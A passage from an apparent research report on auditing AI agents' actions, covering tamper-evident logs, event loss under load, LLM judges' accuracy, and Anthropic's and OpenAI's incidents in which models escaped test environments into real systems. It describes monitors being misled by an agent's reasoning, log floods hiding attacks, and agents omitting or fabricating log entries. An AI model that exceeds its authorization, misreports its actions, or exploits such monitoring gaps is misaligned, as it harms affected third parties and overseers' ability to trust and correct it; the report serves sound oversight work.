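| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restores only the files it tracks, so files the agent created stayed behind. Adding the clean command removed them, but Git still didn't restore changed file permissions. An auditor who relies on Git to list an agent's changes should expect similar gaps.

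Cordon's guarantees end once an effect leaves the outbox. It can record that a message went out and avoid sending it again after a crash, but it can't undo a disclosure or recover a payment that the recipient won't return. Holding an effect in the outbox also doesn't help when the agent needs a response to continue, as with a question to a supplier.

Even a change that looks easy to reverse may already have had consequences. If the nightly job has run with the new setting, restoring the old one corrects the next run but doesn't undo what the last run did. Alex would need snapshots from before and after that run to find what it changed.

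## Can the record itself be trusted?

A log or snapshot helps Alex only if it is accurate, and it can fail him in four ways:

- Nobody recorded the event. If the kernel's logging rules don't cover reads, the log has no entry for the credentials file.
- The entry got lost. The logger may have run out of buffer space during the run and discarded the entry for one of Sam's files.
- Someone altered the entry later, for example by changing the owner of a deleted file from Sam to Alex.
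- The entry was false from the start. The harness may have copied the agent's description of its script, "removes Alex's old build files", although the script did more than that.

Shaw (2026) writes in *No Decision Without a Record* that most research on trustworthy logs deals with alteration. The usual protection is a hash chain.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash function H computes short codes like the ones Tripwire stores for each file. Changing a text changes its code, and finding another text with the same code is meant to be infeasible. In a hash chain, the logger stores a code with each entry eᵢ that also depends on the code before it:

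hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

The symbol || joins two texts, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The demonstration log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the word "GENESIS". Suppose Alex's log has three entries:

- e₁: script deletes 15 files owned by Alex, with h₁ = H(h₀ || e₁)
- e₂: script deletes 2 files owned by Sam, with h₂ = H(h₁ || e₂)
- e₃: agent posts to the team channel, with h₃ = H(h₂ || e₃)

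Someone then changes "Sam" to "Alex" in e₂. A verifier recomputes h₂, gets a code that differs from the stored one, and reports a mismatch at the second entry. If the person also replaces the stored h₂ with the recomputed code, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because h₃ was computed from the old h₂. If the person recomputes and replaces h₃ as well, the whole chain verifies.

To detect that, Alex needs a copy of the original h₃, called an outside checkpoint, stored where the person can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents an authorization system for agents, suggests keeping the checkpoint in storage that prevents overwriting or in a public append-only log. The checkpoint has to be made before the tampering, because a later copy would match the altered version.

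| What happened | Chain alone | Chain and a checkpoint of h₃ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edited e₂ and left the codes alone | mismatch | mismatch |
| Someone edited e₂ and recomputed h₂ and h₃ | verifies | mismatch |
| Someone removed e₃ | verifies | mismatch |
| The logger never wrote e₂ | verifies | verifies |
| The logger wrote "Alex" in e₂ by mistake | verifies | verifies |

In the last two rows, the error was there before anyone computed a code, so the chain protects the wrong version.

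Signatures have the same limit. A signature shows that someone with a particular secret key approved an entry, so an outsider can't forge one. But if the harness holds the key, anyone who controls the harness can sign a false entry or a rewritten chain. Some loggers therefore change the key after every entry and overwrite the old one, so a later intruder can't re-create the protection on earlier entries. The intruder may still be able to cut off the end of the log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on loggers that store their integrity codes unencrypted beside the entries. The intruder deletes the newest entries and restores an older code that matches the remaining ones. The paper's own logger, Nitro, encrypts the stored codes to prevent this.

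Designers of such systems often acknowledge these limits. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that publishing a record's hash can prove that the record existed and hasn't changed, but not that it is true or that anyone authorized the action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that completeness is not one of its goals.

### Why outside records count for more

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no amount of sealing solves the problem when the people under audit write the log. The proof uses two histories that leave the same record, like the pair from Alex's server. If the agent omits a forbidden action from its log, the entries, signatures and checkpoints look just as they would if it had never taken the action, so an auditor who has only those can never conclude that the agent complied.

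A constructed example in the same work shows how an outside record helps. A firm's agent keeps a signed, chained log that lists three external emails with attachments. The log passes verification, but the firm's mail gateway, which handles every external email, lists four. Comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

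The comparison should go in both directions. A gateway entry missing from the agent's log suggests an omission, and an agent entry missing from the gateway's log suggests a fabrication. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

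The agent's own report is weaker evidence than either log because the agent chooses what to put in it, and its written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. An outside recorder avoids that problem only if the agent can't write to the recorder's log, use its signing key or produce the same effects by a route it doesn't record. Someone who wanted to hide an action would then have to falsify the records in two systems so that they matched.

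An agent's operator may still be able to tamper with a log that the agent can't alter. If Alex's employer runs both the agent and the logger, Alex can use the log to check the agent. But a customer who distrusts the employer can't rely on the log in the same way, and needs a checkpoint or a second record held by someone else.

### Lost entries

Linux Audit, the logging system from Alex's server, puts events into a buffer, and a background program writes them to disk. *Ellipsis* (2022) explains that the buffer overflows when programs make system calls faster than the background program can save the events. A logger with a full buffer has to discard the new event, overwrite an old one or delay the work being logged. *Influence of Logging Frameworks on Bind9* (2026) describes a logger for internet name servers that offers the first two options, and notes that a server can refuse any request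 it has no room to log.

In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured how many events monitoring tools lose when a program produces a flood of them. On a virtual machine with 32 processor cores, two widely used monitors, Sysdig and LTTng, lost 98.5% and 71.9% of system call events, respectively. Linux Audit lost nearly all events once the program reached 1% of its top speed.

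The researchers then used a flood of web requests to hide an attack on another application on the same server. They tried this 120 times against each monitor and counted a success when the monitor recorded nothing about the attacker's connection. The attack succeeded every time against Sysdig and Linux Audit, 107 times against LTTng, and never against the researchers' own system, NoDrop. NoDrop makes each program use its own processing time to save its events, so a program that floods the log mainly slows itself. Applications ran 6.58% slower on average with NoDrop than with no monitoring.

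An agent can cause such losses without trying to, since a large build makes a great many system calls. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues ran seven demanding workloads on four loggers. One of the workloads, compiling the Linux kernel, resembles what coding agents do:

| Logger | Protects against tampering | Events lost, range over seven workloads | Events lost while compiling Linux |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
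| QuickLog2 | yes | 31–98% | 31% |
| eAudit | no | 0–5% | 0% |
| eAudit with Nitro's protection added | yes | 10–52% | 10% |
| Nitro | yes | 0–2% | 0% |

The second and third rows show the risk of adding a hash chain to an existing logger. The added protection slowed eAudit, so it lost far more events. These are stress tests, and ordinary work should cause smaller losses.

Even a small loss can matter if it removes the wrong entry. *WOOTdroid* (Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single missing connection breaks the link between a suspicious file and its destination. On Android phones, the paper's tracer recorded 33% more system calls than ftrace, a standard Linux tool that silently overwrites old events when its buffer is full.

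Alex can notice some losses if the logger numbers each event before buffering it, because a discarded event leaves a gap in the numbers. If the logger assigns numbers only when it writes to disk, the surviving entries are numbered consecutively and the loss doesn't show. Neither method reveals a loss at the end of the log.

Shaw tested a logger that makes the agent wait instead. It is part of a service that allows or refuses tool calls, and it saves each decision to disk before answering. If the save fails, it returns an error. Shaw subjected it to 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network failures and full storage. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that a client had received. In a comparison version, the database confirmed each entry before it was on disk. Crashes erased 7 decisions over five runs, and every hash chain still passed verification.

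Waiting for the disk limits logging speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could record a median of 58.5 decisions a second. That is more than enough for one agent's tool calls but much too slow for its system calls.

Even the complete log didn't show which calls ran. Another 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second limit, and 287 requests got no answer although the log recorded a decision. A client that refuses to act without a timely answer would have run none of those calls. By default, the product's client runs a call if no answer arrives and notes the gap in its own file. An auditor needs to know which setting applied, and may need that file too.

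### Checking a rule on an incomplete log

An auditor with an incomplete log can still reach some conclusions. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) treats each fact a rule depends on as true, false or unknown. A fact may be unknown because it concerns the future, another system holds the record, the log has a gap, or it calls for human judgement. The algorithm resolves every condition it can and returns the rest as a shorter rule, to be checked by a person or against a later log.

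Suppose Alex's rule is that every deleted file must have been outdated, and must either have belonged to him or have had its owner's consent:

φ = ∀f (deleted(f) → (belongs(f, Alex) ∨ consented(f)) ∧ outdated(f))

The kernel's log lists 17 deletions with their owners. Any consent would be in the team's chat history, which Alex hasn't obtained yet, and only a person can judge whether a file was outdated. The algorithm goes through the deletions:

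1. For each of Alex's 15 files, the condition about ownership or consent is true. What remains is outdated(f).
2. For each of Sam's two files, belongs(f, Alex) is false. What remains is consented(f) ∧ outdated(f).
3. For deletions that aren't in the log, the original rule remains. Call this part φ′.

The result is a list of 19 open conditions, together with φ′.

Alex gets the chat history, which is complete for the period, and finds no consent from Sam. Both consent conditions are therefore false, which makes the whole rule false. This means the agent broke the rule, and nobody has to judge whether any of the 17 files was outdated. If the chat history had gaps, the lack of a message would not prove that Sam never consented, and both conditions would stay unknown.

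If Sam had consented to both deletions, 17 judgements and φ′ would remain. Alex can remove φ′ only with evidence that the log contains every deletion. Zhao proves more generally that one authenticated violation is enough to refute a claim that an agent followed its policy, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no violation is missing from the record.

Garg and colleagues applied their method to the 84 clauses of the US health privacy rule that govern sending information. They estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The method handles missing entries but not false ones. A later log can turn "unknown" into "true" or "false" but can't reverse a fact already settled. If someone had changed Sam's name to Alex's in the kernel's log, the algorithm would have treated the files as Alex's.

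### Two drafts for a common format

Auditing would be easier if every harness recorded the same things. Two 2026 proposals for this are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Neither is a standard, since a draft lasts at most six months and its authors can replace or withdraw it at any time.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a record format in detail. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes who should record what, with example fields labeled as placeholders.

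| | Sharif | Kuehlewind and Birkholz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main fields | Agent and version, session, time, type of action, outcome, whether the entry came before or after the action, hash of the previous entry | Event, time, acting agent, person it acts for, chain of delegation, permissions in force and their expiry |
| Who writes the record | The agent at low trust levels, preferably a separate component at higher ones | User's side, agent and outside service each write their own |
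| Protection | Hash chain, with optional signatures and outside timestamps | Optional proof of what software made the record, and optional entry in an append-only public log |
| Status | Second version, August 2026, meant to become a standard, expires 19 February 2027 | First version, May 2026, informational only, expiry date 19 November 2026 |

The drafts differ in how they link a delegation to an action. In Sharif's format, an entry written before the action records the decision to allow it, and the entry written afterwards can refer back to that decision. When one agent hands work to another, a delegation entry names the recipient, lists any constraints, and stores a hash of the task description.

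In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, every action record carries an identifier for the whole job, the identifier of the event that led to the action, and the chain of delegation from the user to the agent that acted. If Alex's sub-agent deleted Sam's files, an auditor could use these to trace the deletion back through the delegation to Alex's request. Separate records list each grant, approval, narrowing, revocation and expiry, and reading them in order shows what was authorized at any moment.

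Neither format would necessarily show whose files the agent deleted. Sharif's format stores a hash of a tool call's arguments and forbids storing the raw input and output. The example action record from Kuehlewind and Birkholz includes a calendar service and the operation "create_event", but no details of the event. Zhao finds a similar gap in a third draft, whose minimum fields omit arguments such as an email's recipient. So Alex would have to save the full call elsewhere, and could use Sharif's hash to check that his copy is genuine.

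According to Shaw, a later revision of Sharif's draft adds signed statements that a log is complete. Such a statement is only as reliable as the person or program that signs it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone who keeps a record colludes.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months.

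These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 postponed their start from August 2026, the date Sharif's draft still gives. Zhao, who cites the regulation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices, which have their own EU safety rules. An agent that clears build files would probably fall under neither annex.

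Even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question about an agent's authority, or who should write them. A company could have the logs the Act requires and still be unable to show that its agent stayed within its authorization.

### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A detailed log can itself disclose sensitive information. If a monitor copies the agent's traffic with the language model as plain text, any credentials the agent sent to the model end up in the log, and everyone who can read the log can use them. On a shared server, a log of every opened file also shows what Sam and his colleagues were working on.

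Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that linking records also creates a privacy risk, because the identifier connecting a request to its effects lets outside services trace a user's activity from one service to another. Even a public log that holds only hashes reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them.

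Hashing protects predictable information poorly. Someone who knows the names of the 20 build files and the form of the deletion call can hash each possible call and see which hash matches the one in the record. An auditor can also learn very little from a hash unless somebody has kept the original.

Deleting old data can conflict with a hash chain, because erasing an entry changes its hash. Sharif's solution replaces the entry with a marker that contains the old hash, and verifiers accept the mismatch. But someone who wanted to hide the deletion of Sam's files could replace the entry that recorded it with the same kind of marker, so an auditor should check who erased each entry and why. *aiAuthZ* avoids the mismatch by keeping sensitive content outside the text that the chain covers. An administrator can then erase the content without changing the decision or its hash, and the chain records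 the erasure as a new entry.

The best way to limit the drawbacks of keeping a record is to decide in advance what the audit needs. Zhao recommends that the outside record contain only the fields the rule requires, with limits on who can read them and for how long. To check the deletions, Alex needs each file's path and owner, the time of deletion and the process responsible, but not the file's contents. He needs the full text of the team message, though, to tell whether it contained the credentials. The time limit shouldn't be too short, since Sam may not look for his missing files for months.

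## How well do language models judge recorded actions?

Even a complete and accurate record wouldn't show whether Alex's agent was allowed to post to the team channel. His request doesn't mention the channel, so software has no formula to check, and someone has to decide whether the message was a normal part of the clean-up. A person can do that for one run, but for thousands, companies and researchers usually use another language model, called a judge.

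### What the judge reads and what it is asked

A judge receives a prompt with part of the record, a question, and a format for the answer. In AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Its prompt contains the whole run, file snapshots, the simulated services' logs, and the task's list of forbidden actions. The judge must reason step by step, cite line numbers, name any forbidden action that occurred, and answer yes or no.

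The prompt also ranks the evidence. Final file contents and the services' logs come first. The agent's closing message comes second to last, above fragments of terminal output, which may be cut off. If the agent writes that it included something in an email, the judge should treat this as a strong admission.

For Alex's run, each kind of evidence would add something different:

| Evidence | What it tells the judge |
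| --- | --- |
| Request | Alex asked the agent to clear his own old build files |
| Tool calls | The agent ran a script and posted a message |
| Tool results | Whether the agent had seen who owned each file |
| System call log and state diff | 17 deletions, a credentials read and a changed setting |
| Agent's reasoning | Why the agent thought it could do these things |

A judge catches few violations unless it can read the request. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on the actions of penetration-testing agents, which attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The tasks tempted agents to cross a limit in the request, such as a ban on touching a particular machine. When the judges saw only a general policy and the proposed tool call, the median judge caught 0.5% of the violations. Once they could also read the request, they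 caught between 60% and 94%.

Cutting the record short can also distort the verdicts. Siu and colleagues used a judge to classify the reasons agents gave for refusing planted instructions, and it labelled 55 of 148 refusals ambiguous. When they repeated the test with nine models and gave the judge the full text of each response, most of the ambiguous labels disappeared.

A judge may detect a problem but have no suitable way to report it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its judge scores each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or the confirmation step, and the judge scored 113 of those under "brand voice". None of the notes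 caused a conversation to fail the product's quality gate, because the gate used only crashes and a few fixed checks, not the judge's scores.

In other batches, that gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems and none of 23 confirmed defects. These results reflect how the company set up the scoring and the gate more than how well the judge could read a conversation. If a judge were asked only how helpful Alex's agent was, it might likewise mention Sam's files in passing and still give the run a good score.

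### Comparing verdicts with human labels

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs. The share of matching verdicts can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Elkoussy and Perez provide a clear example, although they compared their judge with a formal check instead of a person. The question was whether the trace supported every factual claim in an agent's answer. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but the judge answered yes for only 6.4% of them and the formal check for 20.9%. Two methods that answered independently at those rates would agree by chance on

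0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 ≈ 75.4%

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.776 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

A human annotator agreed with AuthorizationBench's judge on 97 of 100 runs without having seen its verdicts. With so few runs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. Because only one person annotated the runs, the result also doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

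The judge's task was easier than an open search because it had a list of actions to look for. A judge can check the kernel's log to see whether the agent deleted a file belonging to Sam without considering what Alex's request allowed. To find out whether the agent did anything Alex hadn't authorized, the judge has to identify every effect, work out the limits of the request, and compare the two, and it might not check the nightly job at all. The 97% therefore measures how well the judge recognises listed actions, and the judge could be much worse at finding unlisted ones.

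*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) used a stronger design to test a judge on agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow. Two of the researchers labelled 50 tasks independently and settled their disagreements without looking at the judge's labels. The questions were again about particular events, and the judge matched the agreed labels on 98% of tasks for how an agent responded to a favour, 96% for whether the other agent had asked it directly, and 92% for whether the favour was requested or volunteered (kappa 0.97, 0.92 and 0.83).

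### When people disagree about the answer

People often disagree about whether an action is in scope, even when they have all the evidence. Caldwell and colleagues had five professional penetration testers label each of 4,897 tool calls after reading the request and everything the agent had done up to that point. The testers disagreed on 11.9% of the calls (kappa 0.64), which is more than the 7.7% that a majority labelled as violations.

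To express this disagreement as a score, the researchers compared each tester with the majority of the other four. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of violations caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The testers averaged 0.78, and individual scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.89.

The benchmark treats the majority's label as correct, so a three-to-two vote counts as much as a unanimous one. But a judge whose label matches two of the five testers has made a different kind of mistake from one that misses a deletion. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that its judge and human annotators differed mostly over interpretation. In one run, the judge and the annotator agreed that the agent had looked at the metadata of some records but never opened them. The judge rated this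 as safe handling of the sensitive data, while the annotator concluded that the run hadn't tested how the agent would handle it.

An auditor should ask the judge separately what happened and whether the request covered it. The first question normally has a correct answer, but the second may not if the request is vague. In that case, it would be more honest to report how the human labels divided than to report only the majority's view. The auditor could also let the judge answer "unclear", provided it names the missing fact or the ambiguous words, so that the auditor can tell an incomplete record from an ambiguous request.

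### How accurate are the verdicts?

The judges in ScopeJudge are meant to check calls before they run, but the researchers tested them on recorded runs, so the results are also useful for audits. These are some of them:

| Judge | Evidence | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Request | 79% | 40% | 0.53 |
| GLM-5.2 | Request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | 0.64 |
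| GLM-5.2 | Whole run so far, with reasoning | 86% | 53% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Request | 94% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Whole run so far, with reasoning | 84% | 46% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request | 81% | 42% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole run so far, with reasoning | 44% | 58% | 0.50 |

All the judges also had the general policy and the call in question. The best F1, 0.66, is well below the testers' average, and about half of that judge's flags were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed far more violations when it had the whole run, so more evidence didn't always help. The researchers tested each combination once, on one kind of work, with models available in June 2026, and newer models may well do better.

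*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoided human labels by constructing runs with known answers. A script handled 100 simulated refund requests correctly, and software then planted one fault in each of 300 copies of these runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without first checking whether the customer was eligible.

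A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those four kinds of fault. This looks like partial success, but the judge had exactly the same text for the faulty run and its correct original, so it couldn't have detected anything. It simply flagged many correct runs too. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference between the two rates:

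Δ = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the correct runs they came from

Here Δ was zero. When the same model could read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs, for a Δ of 1.00. When it could read every step but was told to judge only the reply, Δ fell to 0.69, so the instructions mattered as well as the evidence.

The step-by-step judge was poor at checking the agent's reply. One kind of fault added an invented promise to the reply, in one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording in all 8 runs, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

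Planted faults can also be easier to find than natural ones. The judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases where the agent stopped too early. When a language model handled the refunds instead of the script, it stopped too early in 13 of 60 runs, and the judge flagged 6 of those 13. The same model served as agent and judge in that test, so the comparison is rough.

### Anthropic's test on its own incidents

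In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the agents connected. Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of three of the incidents to find out which would have caught them:

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
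| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber classifiers | would have blocked | would have blocked | would have blocked |
| Auto mode's checker | blocked 66% of actions | blocked 55% of actions | blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | flagged about 1% of actions | flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | would have flagged the incident |

The cyber classifiers check for hacking, whether or not it was authorized. They triggered on the instructions, probably because these described an attack exercise, and would have stopped an authorized exercise too. Anthropic doesn't use them in such exercises because they flag so much. When applied only to the models' actions, they flagged over 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the public internet.

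Auto mode's checker did poorly on the internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the checker is instructed not to block. Another set of monitors, which block attempts to escape an isolated environment, caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic had recently built them for this kind of failure, so this result doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

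The offline monitor is the closest to an auditor's judge because it reviews transcripts afterwards. It is a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter, and is mainly meant to detect catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to judge that the model's actions were permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%.

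The tool results in the same transcript contained plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed these results one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding events. The copies were much more likely than Mythos 5 had been during the incident to conclude that the results came from a real system.

In the internal research model's case, the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged that incident only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. Nothing in the user's messages, the tool calls or their results triggered a flag. The test used three transcripts and no comparable set of authorized runs, so it can't show how often any of these monitors misses violations or raises false alarms.

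### Should the judge read the agent's reasoning?

Auto mode's checker normally reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Giving the checker both made it less accurate on a set of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things users had clearly asked for.

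A checker that isn't shown the agent's messages can still misread the user's. The checker missed 17% of those 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

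Including the agent's reasoning may reveal an intention or an effect that the actions don't. An agent may also have trouble writing its reasoning to deceive a judge. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports an OpenAI study in which reasoning models almost always failed to steer their reasoning deliberately. But an agent whose reasoning is biased can still mislead a judge without trying to. Training could also make reasoning less informative. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training and found no clear loss in how useful it was for monitoring, but it expects that enough grading of this kind would make it less useful.

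ScopeJudge provides little evidence on whether to show judges the agent's reasoning. When judges received the reasoning and the complete tool results instead of summaries, F1 rose slightly for GLM-5.2 (from 0.64 to 0.66) and fell for Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 0.42 to 0.37). Because both changed together, the effect of the reasoning alone is unknown.

A sensible compromise is to judge each run twice, once without the agent's reasoning and once with it, and to flag the run if either verdict is bad. Including the reasoning can then add a flag but can't remove one. On Anthropic's transcripts, the judge without the reasoning would have caught Mythos 5, and the judge with it would have caught the internal research model. Using both judges produces more false alarms, since each adds its own.

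### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a company has 10,000 recorded runs, 100 of which contain a violation. Its judge catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 runs with a violation | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 runs without one | 495 | 9,405 |

The judge raises 585 flags, of which 90 (about 15%) are right. About 95% of its verdicts are correct overall, but a judge that never flagged anything would be correct 99% of the time.

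A flag from this judge is therefore a reason to review a run, not a finding against the agent. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 585 flagged runs would take about 98 hours, including 82 spent on acceptable runs. That is still far less than the almost 1,700 hours needed to review all 10,000 runs.

Reducing false alarms would save the reviewers far more time than reducing misses. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable runs instead of 5%, the share of its flags that are right would rise from 15% to about 64%. Catching 95% of the violations instead of 90% would raise that share only to 16%.

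Auto mode's checker has two stages. The first is quick, but it wrongly flags 8.5% of acceptable actions and misses 6.6% of violations. The second is slower and reviews the actions the first stage flagged, which lowers the overall false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. For 10,000 actions with 100 violations, the first stage alone would catch 93 violations and raise about 840 false alarms, while both stages together would catch 83 and raise about 40.

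These rates are per action, and the runs in ScopeJudge averaged 49 tool calls. If a judge wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable calls and its errors are independent, a run of 49 acceptable calls has an 18% chance of at least one flag.

Establishing a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of evidence. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 1% of runs contained violations, only about a fifth of the judge's flags would be right. A company would need about 3,000 correct runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

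Asking the same judge several times may not help much. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three verdicts from the same model, and the vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those 42 cases, the model did not flag the run in any of its three verdicts.

Human reviewers get tired too. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's checker blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The study is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone whose job is to investigate flags would probably be more careful, but could also stop paying attention after many false alarms. A company can check for this by adding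 runs with known violations to the queue and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

Monitors can have very low flag rates. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 of them, or at most one in 10,000, raised alerts of moderate severity. Staff reviewed the alerts, many of which came from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but this is weak evidence about its miss rate because employees can report only what they notice.

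Misses are hard to find by sampling. In the example of 10,000 runs, 10 violations remain among 9,415 unflagged runs, so a random sample of 300 would contain 0.3 violations on average, and a reviewer would probably find none. The company can instead estimate the total with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Zhang, Wang and Lei apply to judges:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 1%

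The result is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the company believed this rate was 4.5% instead of 5%, it would estimate that 1.6% of runs contained a violation. The correction is useless for a check that never flags anything, like the ordering agent's quality gate.

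## What have reviews of real incidents found and missed?

The judges in those tests read transcripts that someone had already selected. An organisation reviewing its own agents must first find the right records, and the review can fail at that step. Suppose Alex's agent worked on two servers. If he checks only the first server's logs, he makes an error of coverage and will miss whatever the agent did on the second, however carefully he reads. If he reads the right log but mistakes Sam's files for his own, he makes an error of judgement.

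The two errors multiply. If a review searches a share c of the runs with violations and recognises a share r of the violations it reads, it finds

share found = c × r

A review that covers 80% of such runs and recognises 90% of the violations in the runs it covers finds 72% of all the violations. If it recognised every violation in those runs, it would still find only 80%.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

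On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. It began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, in which models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, the earliest from April.

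Each model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts set no limits on where to look and wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

The written authorization therefore contained a false statement where it should have set a limit. No wording could have authorized the break-ins, because Anthropic had no authority over the other organisations' systems. But an auditor who read only the prompts might conclude that the agents had stayed within their scope.

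In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the environment turns out to have internet access.

Evidence of the problem had existed for weeks. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Someone reading a network log could have spotted this without interpreting the request, because a sealed environment should have almost no outside traffic. In another incident, a public software registry took about an hour to automatically remove what the agent had published. Neither event led Anthropic or Irregular to discover the open connection.

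Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the activity either. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

Anthropic later said that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

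### The transcripts that the first search missed

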